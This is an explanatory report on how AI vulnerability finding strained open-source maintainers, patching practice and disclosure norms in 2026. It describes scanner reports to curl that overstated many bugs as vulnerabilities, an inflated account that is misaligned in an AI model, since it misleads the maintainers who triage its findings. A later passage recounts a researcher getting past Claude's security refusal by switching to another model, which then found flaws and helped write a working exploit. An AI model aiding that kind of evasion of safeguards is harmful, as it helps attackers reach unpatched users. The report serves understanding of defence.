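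One report that autumn described a serious flaw in how curl uploaded data over HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share a connection. During an upload, curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could trigger the error. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) reported that a demonstration had used the flaw to run code, though only under strict conditions. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) called the flaw "one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time" and the report "awesome". It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the curl project had rated high severity.

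The curl maintainers brought their next release forward by a few weeks to fix a flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*), and published the fix on 14 October. In his newsletter of 14 November 2026, Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding the flaw. This was a much better result than in May, when Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl.

The discovery persuaded him that curl should join OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic had launched on 8 October to scan important open-source projects. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 reported vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one of them medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

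| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended replacing curl's correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Garrity had questioned Anthropic's rate of valid findings using an interim count, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In the final count, Claude had identified a real problem in 41 of 45 reports, or 91%, close to the 94.2% from the outside firms. But only 11% of the reports described a vulnerability. The curl results are not strictly comparable with the firms' results, since no person had reviewed the curl reports before Anthropic sent them, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, 80% of these reports were about ordinary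 bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He complained that they were far too long even when the problem was simple, and that many of the bugs were theoretical and no user had ever run into them. He thought it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if later scans turned up equally trivial problems.

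Yet curl mostly kept up. Thirteen days after the email arrived, the project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. But curl has seven experienced people to call on, which few volunteer projects do, and even so, Stenberg wrote that making room for any other development had become a challenge.

### Companies that employ their own engineers

Companies that fix their own code have been faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by then. Anthropic said this was largely because companies can change their own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated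 disclosure and a volunteer.

Microsoft has paid engineers, but it still had a backlog of unpatched flaws. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained internal documents and viewed a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting about Project Glasswing. About 50 employees had access to Mythos Preview, which in April alone had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a product governments and businesses use to manage documents. Microsoft had also found hundreds of serious flaws in other popular products, and most still had no patch.

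A manager described the effort to catch up as "a mad dash". Staff were working towards 31 May, the date by which they assumed everyone else would have a comparable model. But the presentation showed that the SharePoint team would fix the critical flaws first and the important ones in August, and then start on roughly 300 moderate ones.

Microsoft released patches for more than 200 flaws in June, which experts called a record, and for more than 600 in July. Not all of these flaws were necessarily found with Mythos Preview. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica how many of the flaws discussed in May it had since fixed, so it isn't clear whether the backlog shrank. Former employees said the company treats fixing security problems as a cost and prefers to put its best engineers on new products, which suggests the shortage was partly a choice.

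Attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so the order in which Microsoft fixed flaws carries its own risk. Vinh Nguyen, an Anthropic adviser and former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that Microsoft might be underestimating that risk. He wanted companies to assign staff to flaws of every severity. Microsoft replied that its assessments had long accounted for such combinations. If Nguyen is right, Claude's many low-severity findings may matter more than Stenberg's experience suggests, but fixing them all would take far more people than most projects have.

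### Ways to reduce the backlog

By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its main response to its shortage of reviewers was OSS Scanner, which sends reports straight from the model to projects that opt in, with no human review. Maintainers get the findings sooner, and because they know the code, they may be able to judge a report faster than an outside firm.

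The service also leaves maintainers to do the checking that Anthropic couldn't manage. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argued that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have. Anthropic largely concedes this on its own *OSS Scanner* page, which says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Overloaded projects, the main concern here, are better off staying out.

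KIberblick favours checking every finding before anyone sends it. The site runs a small AI search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of them and credits its careful checks, which also limit how many flaws it can report. It sent each project about as many reports as Anthropic did, roughly eight compared with seven or eight, so better reports may well explain some of the difference in fix rates. But KIberblick chose its own projects and is judging its own work, and maintainers would also have had more time to fix flaws that were reported earlier.

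Funding could pay for more people to do this checking. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports. Stenberg's experience suggests that triage is the right place to spend the money. But the money may be hard to spend well, because deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability requires knowing how people use the software, which a newcomer would need time to learn.

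AI can also write patches, but there is little evidence of how good they are. Several of the 45 reports to curl came with suggested fixes. Stenberg found some of them almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. He did not count how many were usable. The 2,100 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's customers patched suggest that AI is useful when a company's own engineers can review its work. But Anthropic didn't say how many suggested fixes those engineers rejected or rewrote.

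Outsiders also send curl a growing number of code changes written partly with AI. Stenberg doesn't object to good ones, but he suspects some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. In October, the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI. Confirmed vulnerabilities at curl are usually quick to fix, so even perfect AI patches would save its maintainers less time than reliable reports of which bugs are vulnerabilities.

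## Can organisations install fixes faster, and at what cost?

Once a patch exists, the owners of the affected machines still have to install it. They were slow to do so in 2025, before most of them faced AI-driven attackers, and slower than in 2024. The best figures concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records flaws that attackers have used. The list had 1,814 entries by early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

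### How long installation takes

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives figures from the latest annual report on data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. The report covers about 13,000 organisations and incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon looked at whether an organisation had fixed a flaw completely, so a company that has updated 990 of its 1,000 laptops would not count as having done so.

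Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, instead counts cases, where each case is one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports the results. The two sets of figures appear to conflict because they measure different things.

| Measure (KEV flaws only) | 2025 | Year before |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws that organisations had fixed completely | 26% | 38% |
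| Median time to a complete fix | 43 days | 32 days |
| Cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 35% | 27% |
| Median time from detecting a case to closing it | 9 days | 9 days |

Staff had more work but weren't neglecting it, since they still closed a typical case in nine days. Qualys recorded 527 million cases in 2025, up 78% in a year, and the backlog grew even though organisations closed more cases than ever. Some of that growth may have come only from Qualys scanning more machines. But CISO Platform, a site for security managers, cites Verizon data showing that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11, and that number doesn't depend on how many machines anyone scanned.

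Fixing every machine takes much longer than fixing a typical one because of the last few machines. No fix was expected for about 9% of the cases, or 47 million. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools cannot close the gap while people still have to approve each step, and recommends automatic patching, which Qualys sells. The figures support the conclusion better than the recommendation, because a machine that nobody has patched for a year may be one that nobody can patch.

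The neglected products are often ones that attackers target. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) lists development tools, virtual machine software and remote management tools as the worst categories. In *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, Krebs (2026) quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who found that 44% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in management and remote-access tools or in edge devices, such as the gateways staff use to connect from home.

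### How soon attacks begin

*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came on average a week before the patch was released (Kutscher, 2026). The report's figures come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 (Mandiant, 2026).

A mean can hide how many attacks faster patching would prevent. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws three days after each is patched, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, but anyone who installed each patch within two days would have avoided the attacks on nine of the ten flaws. However, Kutscher writes that attackers "routinely" act before a patch exists, and faster installation doesn't help against those attacks until the patch is released.

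Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated and 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, where exploits overtook stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. So even instant patching would have prevented less than a third of the break-ins, because the rest began in other ways, such as with a phone call that tricked an employee.

These figures describe the situation before Anthropic's warning. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says AI has cut the time to exploit from months to hours, but its data come from 2025, and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

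The evidence for 2026 is thinner. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws that Microsoft had published by 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 number. Microsoft had marked only 21 as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026) quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, who isn't reassured by this. He thinks attackers are using fewer zero-days because AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, more attacks will come after a patch is released, when installing it quickly helps.

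Attacks can start before a typical organisation has installed a fix. The maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on web servers, released a fix for a flaw on 21 October. CISA had confirmed attacks by 6 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*. An organisation that took 43 days, Verizon's median, would have finished on 3 December.

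### Why it takes weeks

An organisation first has to know that it runs the affected software. The faulty code in Node.js was Brotli, a bundled decompression component, so searching a list of purchased products for "Brotli" would have found nothing. Automatic updates help but can fail unnoticed. Krebs quotes Lee Neely, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advising people to check every Apple device and not to "assume the fixes went out automatically".

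*Oracle Critical Patch Updates*, a University of Idaho planning page for a database, shows the later steps more clearly. Oracle released its April security fixes on 21 April 2026, and the version the university needed reached Oracle's cloud service on 8 May. The university planned to install it on a test system at 5 a.m. on 12 May and on the live one at 11 p.m. on Friday 29 May. Staff had to file a change request, coordinate with an outside supplier, announce the outage and adjust the monitoring system for it. They expected the database to be down for one to three hours.

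The university planned the installation for 38 days after Oracle's release, with an outage of three hours at most. It spent 17 days waiting for the version to become available and left another 17 between the test and the live installation. The wait after the test gives problems time to appear and lets the university choose an hour when few people need the database. Shortening it would mean accepting an outage at a worse time or a less thorough test.

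Restarts also cause delay, because a server is unavailable while it restarts and employees put off restarting their own machines. Microsoft now delivers some fixes as hotpatches, which change Windows while it is running. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft also releases its most urgent fixes outside its monthly schedule, but most patches still follow that schedule.

Customers who delay installing patches take a known risk. Oracle (2026) warned in its April advisory that some attacks had succeeded because customers hadn't applied available patches.

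### Software makers speed up

Several large software makers changed their release schedules in 2026. Mozilla was one of the first, moving from monthly to roughly weekly small updates. It is also releasing main versions faster. Firefox 160 appeared on 10 November, 33 weeks after Firefox 149. Mozilla released eleven versions in that time, while a four-weekly schedule would have produced about eight. Google had been updating Chrome weekly since 2023.

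Oracle used to release security fixes four times a year. Since 28 May 2026, it has also issued a smaller monthly release for critical flaws. It is moving Java towards monthly updates too, and has told customers to prepare for several in 2027. According to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), Adobe now releases patches on the second and fourth Tuesdays of the month. The review welcomed the change as a way to split "a monster release" into manageable parts.

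Microsoft kept its monthly schedule. In May, in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), it called the schedule a "predictable rhythm" and told customers to expect larger releases and more emergency updates between them. A year ago Microsoft was fixing around 100 flaws a month. It fixed more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. Oracle's quarterly release grew from 481 patches in April to 1,449 in July, its largest up to then, according to Oracle's *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026).

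Most of November's 726 Windows fixes arrive together in one monthly update for each machine, so the extra work is in testing rather than installation. If an update changes ten times as much code, it could break something in more ways, and the change responsible is harder to find.

Faster releases shorten only the software maker's part of the patch gap. A university whose patching process takes 38 days can't keep up with monthly database updates, because the next one arrives before it has installed the last. In July, Oracle urged customers to move to monthly patching immediately, but they still need staff and quiet periods, such as Friday nights, to install the updates.

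### New deadlines

On 10 June, CISA (2026) set new patching deadlines for US federal agencies in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. One reason it gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. An agency asks whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in, and whether they would gain total or only partial control.

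CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

| | Exposed, automatable | Exposed, not automatable | Not exposed, automatable | Not exposed, not automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On KEV, total control** | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
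| **On KEV, partial control** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Not on KEV, total control** | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| **Not on KEV, partial control** | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

The directive tells agencies to patch a few flaws much faster and most others more slowly. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA hopes the time agencies save on the 60% will offset the time they spend on the 1%.

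Goettl counted about 95,000 new CVEs across all software in 2026 by early November, but only 217 additions to the KEV list. An organisation that treats every patch as urgent will therefore spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. But a flaw joins the list only after somebody has noticed an attack. Because AI can write exploits within hours, waiting for a flaw to be listed may take too long. The directive partly addresses this by giving agencies three days to fix an exposed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control, even if it isn't on the list.

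AI could also change the answer to the third question. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. Under that assumption, the two "not automatable" columns no longer apply, and no flaw can wait for an upgrade. If attackers' tools become able to automate exploits for most flaws, the 60% will shrink and the work that CISA's approach saves will no longer offset the work it adds.

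Agencies had to start following the new deadlines by 7 December, so there are no results yet. Cloud providers have the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the approval of any that don't comply. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's data give his view some support, since even organisations with strong programmes have 60% to 70% of KEV cases open after seven days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, adds that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or other remedy already exists.

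CISA has set very short deadlines before the change takes full effect. After attacks on the PHP flaws that researchers had rushed to repair in October, it gave federal agencies from Tuesday to Thursday to patch them (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026). At the time, the extent of successful attacks was unclear (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026).

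The directive doesn't bind anyone outside the US government, but the agency's acting director urged everyone to adopt similar rules, in remarks quoted in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told CyberScoop that Britain and India had issued similar guidance. Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate, which many government suppliers need, has for years required critical and high-risk fixes within 14 days. The payment card industry's standard allows a month for critical fixes.

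### When the update does the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected machines kept crashing before they could download a correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

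CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon update is the standard example of the dangers of haste, but people often draw too broad a lesson from it. The update was a file specifying which attacks Falcon should look for, not a patch for a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to run an older version of the software. Machines crashed almost immediately, so a trial on a small group would have revealed the fault within minutes. An organisation can guard against this kind of failure by waiting a few hours rather than weeks.

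Subtler faults take longer to show. A hospital may discover only at the end of the month that an update has broken the program that prints its invoices. For some of these faults, Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback can reverse the one change that caused the problem and leave the rest of the update in place. Organisations that can easily undo a bad change need less testing beforehand, but the tool doesn't work on a machine that won't start.

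A malicious update is harder to catch, because its makers want it to work normally. In September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up his login, and published altered versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The altered versions stayed up for about two hours. Only people who updated during that time received them, so updating promptly was what exposed them to the attack.

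Some developers therefore wait before they adopt a new version, a practice known as a *cooldown*. The security engineer William Woodruff recommended one in November 2025 after looking at ten attacks on software packages, eight of which had lasted less than a week. Several package managers, the tools that download components for programmers, can now refuse any version younger than a chosen age. Woodruff argued that attacks would still be discovered if everybody waited, because security companies find most malicious packages by scanning new releases automatically.

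A week's wait doesn't stop every attack. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and about five weeks passed before an engineer noticed it. If developers applied cooldowns to security fixes, they would also leave known flaws open for a week when attackers can have an exploit the same day, which would conflict directly with Anthropic's advice.

A cooldown, or waiting period before installing a new release, doesn't have to delay security fixes. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's components, applies its cooldown to ordinary new versions but not to security updates. If a public database of advisories lists the installed version as vulnerable and a later one as repaired, Dependabot proposes the repaired version without waiting. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can't skip the cooldown just by calling a release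 a security fix, because someone must first publish an advisory for the flaw.

The exemption can still fail in two ways. If maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, the tool treats the fix as an ordinary release and holds it back. An attacker could also publish a malicious version right after a genuine fix, hoping that people hurrying to install the fix take the newest version instead. Dependabot reduces this risk by choosing the earliest version that contains the fix, but a developer rushing to update everything by hand might still install the newest one.

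### Machines that can't be patched in time

The industrial and medical equipment that Xiao and colleagues worried about can't follow any of these schedules. Often only the manufacturer can change its firmware, the built-in software that operates it. After WannaCry, the National Audit Office found that suppliers generally managed equipment such as MRI scanners, and that hospitals couldn't apply updates themselves. A factory may stop its production line for maintenance only once or twice a year.

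The owners of such machines have to rely on measures that work without the patch. The most direct is to isolate the machine. If a scanner can exchange data only with the hospital's image archive, an attacker on the internet can't reach its flaws, and one who has broken into an office computer has to get past another barrier. Under CISA's table, taking a machine off the public network extends the deadline for an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control from three days to 60, provided that the flaw isn't on the KEV list. FedRAMP likewise gives cloud providers more time for the full fix if they first make the flaw less dangerous.

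*Hardening* takes Rohlf's idea of closing off unneeded code and applies it to whole systems, for instance by turning off services that nobody uses. The next items after patching in Microsoft's May advice were having fewer internet-facing systems and removing old login methods. But each restriction may also stop something an employee relies on, and the security team won't always know in advance.

Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, stops people who have stolen a password. Many break-ins that don't involve an exploit begin with a stolen password. Multi-factor authentication does little against a flaw that lets an attacker avoid the login, and the criminals Google caught in May had built an exploit to bypass it.

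Logs let defenders discover an attack and work out what the intruder touched, though they don't stop it. Kutscher describes spies who hid in network devices for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. By the time those organisations found the intruder, they had deleted the record of how the attack began. He recommends keeping logs much longer and copying them from network devices to central storage, because the devices have little room. He also wants organisations to keep backups separate from the system that manages staff logins, since ransomware groups now try to destroy the backups first.

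In the longer run, software makers can move to languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Rust, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. In Android, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google achieved this largely by writing new code in safer languages rather than replacing the old. Xiao and colleagues also suggest defences built into processors and compilers, such as a protected second copy of the addresses that determine where a program goes next, which makes it harder to turn a memory error into an exploit. None of this helps against logic flaws, and a scanner bought in 2015 will keep its old code until someone replaces it.

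### One hospital's November

In the second week of November 2026, a hypothetical hospital runs its own Exchange mail server, a Node.js website for booking appointments, two domain controllers (the servers that check every login), 3,000 Windows computers, an Oracle database, and a CT scanner that only the supplier may update. Microsoft has just released 1,093 fixes. The hospital has a few people to deal with them, too few to assess each flaw separately. Most of the Windows fixes come as one update, so they have to decide which machines get it first.

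Staff should patch the booking website before installing any of Microsoft's updates. The website's patch is three weeks old, attackers are already using the flaw, and anyone can reach the site. Staff should install the patch the same day, accept an hour without bookings, and then look for signs that someone has already broken in, as CISA's table would also require.

The mail server should get its update that night. One of the Windows fixes repairs a flaw in the search function that attackers can reach through Exchange. Childs called it "a zero-click code execution bug on a high-value target", meaning that nobody at the hospital has to open anything. No attacks are known, but an exploit could exist by the morning. Staff should take a backup, install the update, check that mail still arrives, and restore the backup if it doesn't.

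Organisations can update browsers within the day. Chrome's latest update fixes a zero-day flaw, the sixth in Chrome that year, and if the update goes wrong, people can use another browser for an afternoon.

The hospital should briefly test the update on its ordinary computers. These have the only Microsoft flaw under attack that month, in which a specially made message file causes Outlook to connect to an attacker's server without the usual warning. On a plain reading, CISA's table allows 14 days, because strangers can't reach the computers directly and the flaw gives only partial control. That seems too long for a hospital, where many people open attachments. Staff could install the update on fifty computers, including at least one in every department, watch them for a day, and update the rest over the next three days. Until then, the firewall can block outgoing file-sharing connections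 to the internet, which limits what the flaw can do.

The domain controllers need more care. One fix repairs a flaw that scores 9.8 out of 10 and that Childs thought could be "quite destructive" there, but a faulty update could prevent anyone in the hospital from logging in, including the doctors. Because there are two controllers, staff can avoid most of this problem by updating one, waiting a day or two, and updating the other within the week. CISA's table would allow at least 60 days because nobody can reach the controllers from outside the network, but an attacker who gets into a single office computer could reach them.

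The Oracle database fixes and Adobe's 110 fixes can be tested on a copy and installed during the regular monthly maintenance, because there are no known attacks and the database isn't exposed. The time saved is better spent checking for updates to the gateway that staff use to connect from home, because attackers favour that kind of device and Microsoft's release doesn't cover it.

Until the scanner can be patched, the hospital can put it on its own part of the network, allow it only to send images to the archive, and record every other attempt to connect. It should also ask the supplier when the patch will be ready, because isolation won't protect the scanner if a visiting engineer plugs an infected laptop into it.

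## Should flaws still be kept private for 90 days?

The hospital's choices in November all come after a patch exists. Until then, its safety depends partly on the finder and the maintainers keeping the flaw secret, which by convention they do for up to 90 days. In February, Carlini and colleagues doubted that this convention would last. Nine months later, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero both decided that 90 days was too long.

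The 90-day deadline pressures maintainers to fix a flaw, and keeping the flaw private until then protects users who don't yet have a patch. But secrecy protects them only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If an attacker finds it on day 5, secrecy leaves defenders uninformed for the other 85 days, while the attacker already knows about it.

### Reasons to shorten the window, and to lengthen it

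Anthropic's main stated reason for changing course in November was that it was seeing more cases of two people independently finding the same bug. It wrote that the old norms assumed this was unlikely, but it didn't say how often it was happening. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, has said that the kernel's security list now gets duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before.

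The growing number of reports is an argument for giving maintainers more time. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. In comments that Willison (2026) quoted on 28 August, he said the project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub was taking three or four weeks to assign the project's CVE identifiers, up from two or three days, so he was releasing fixes without them. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

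A longer window would help rclone's maintainers get through a temporary surge of reports, but a permanent one will overwhelm them anyway. If 40 reports arrive every month, the project has to close 40 a month whether each has a deadline of 30 days or 90.

### Anthropic's deadlines

For reports sent before 2027, Anthropic's policy is to publish after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, and generally to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Garrity called these statements contradictory. They are consistent if Anthropic announces the flaw when the patch appears and withholds the full technical details for another 45 days, but Anthropic could have stated this more clearly. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic can adjust any deadline in unusual circumstances.

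For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, the window shrinks to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. The wait after a patch falls to 30 days. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. For flaws that attackers are already using, the window stays at seven days.

Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally accept a maintainer's severity rating over its own. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high therefore gains 15 days. Maintainers have rated far fewer of Claude's findings high or critical than Claude has, so the 45-day window may apply more often than the announcement suggests.

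The new deadlines also don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic had not said which deadline those findings follow. This could be a large exception, because Anthropic had sent well over half of its reports up to November without having an outside firm check them.

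No deadline applies until Anthropic reports a flaw, and the company promises to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many findings. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate flaws at the pace it had kept until then.

### Missed deadlines

Garrity also found in June that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without becoming public and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. He wrote that the next month would show whether the company followed its own policy.

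Anthropic did not always do so. On 16 November it acknowledged that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports on its dashboard under the updated policy. That extension had not run out by early December. Anthropic didn't say how many reports were overdue or whether Garrity's ten were among them. The total number of overdue reports, including those on less serious flaws, is probably in the hundreds, since all of the nearly 1,600 reports sent by 22 May were more than 90 days old by November and maintainers had patched only 629 flaws.

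Anthropic had good reason to hesitate, because publishing a serious unpatched flaw shows attackers what to exploit. But a deadline puts little pressure on maintainers if they expect the finder to stay silent after it passes. Project Zero's deadline worked because Google did publish unpatched flaws, so vendors usually patched in time.

### Proving what Anthropic knew

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check some of the company's claims later without learning about the flaws now. It relies on a *hash function*, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can realistically recover the document from the string, or write a second document that produces the same string.

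For each finding, Anthropic prepares a document that includes the project, the faulty code's location, a description and the steps to reproduce the problem (Anthropic, 2026). It first publishes only the document's hash. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the document too, and anyone can check that the document produces the same hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, so the company can't claim to have known about a flaw earlier than it did.

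The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. The dates come from Anthropic's records, and Anthropic warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. To prove a date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time. A hash also doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the maintainers have heard about it.

Anthropic's ledger had 1,611 entries when it launched in May and 7,349 by 2 November. The company hides the project's name and the type of flaw until the window closes. Project Zero reveals more. In July 2025 Willis announced a trial in which the team would publish the affected product's name, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. This gives companies that use the product some warning, but it also shows attackers which product to examine.

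### When a hint is enough

In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, showed how useful such a hint could be. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a *path traversal* flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. This kind of flaw lets a visitor request files outside the folder a website is supposed to share. Someone had found it with Claude Fable and reported it privately.

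Before he studied the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agent to look for problems in how the code handled file paths. Claude refused because of its security restrictions, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit that worked on a local server in under a minute. He posted the fix publicly so that other programmers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and the release follows a week or two later. Within about ten minutes of his post, his website was receiving attempts at the same kind of attack.

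The experiment is good evidence that an agent can find a flaw when told only which part of a program to search and what type of mistake to look for. But Madhavapeddy knew which code to search, and someone who had heard a vague rumour might not. The requests to his website are harder to interpret, because automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time. The timing makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if attackers were responding to the cohttp flaw, they had a public fix to read, so the requests don't show whether a rumour would have been enough.

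Madhavapeddy also cited an earlier test in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their public descriptions, and 7% without them. Those descriptions contain more detail than a rumour would, but GPT-4 was much weaker than the models of 2026.

He concluded that embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy, no longer give open-source projects much time. Willison thought the speed of discovery seemed incompatible with existing embargo practices and called for new processes, but proposed none. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quoted both men and added only one sentence of his own, agreeing that a rumour was enough.

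According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals included developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a filter in front of a server blocks the attack until someone installs the real fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also presents his argument as a case for faster patches and releases. So he would keep some secrecy, but for the shorter period between writing a fix and releasing it.

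### What others have changed

The Linux kernel's developers drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In late November Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepted a 14-part rewrite of its security reporting guide, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. The developers will now handle AI-found flaws in public, with no embargo. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) says this is because AI finds the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. The developers will also drop a report if its sender doesn't answer their questions within seven days. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the guide has new rules for people reporting a flaw for the first time.

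The kernel's developers had never relied on 90 days of secrecy. Linux distributors, which package the system for users, coordinate on a private mailing list that has long limited embargoes to about two weeks. Under the new rules, attackers can read a fix before the distributors have shipped it.

On 13 November, Project Zero announced a simpler rule than Anthropic's. It will publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline is 90 days now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028, with a few exceptions, such as flaws that attackers are already using. Silvanovich explained that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with makers over whether each one counts as fixed.

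The table shows how many days after a report each rule makes the full details public, leaving aside extensions and exceptions.

| Rule | Fix on day 10 | Fix on day 80 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 40 | 110 | 90 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 55 | 125 | 90 |
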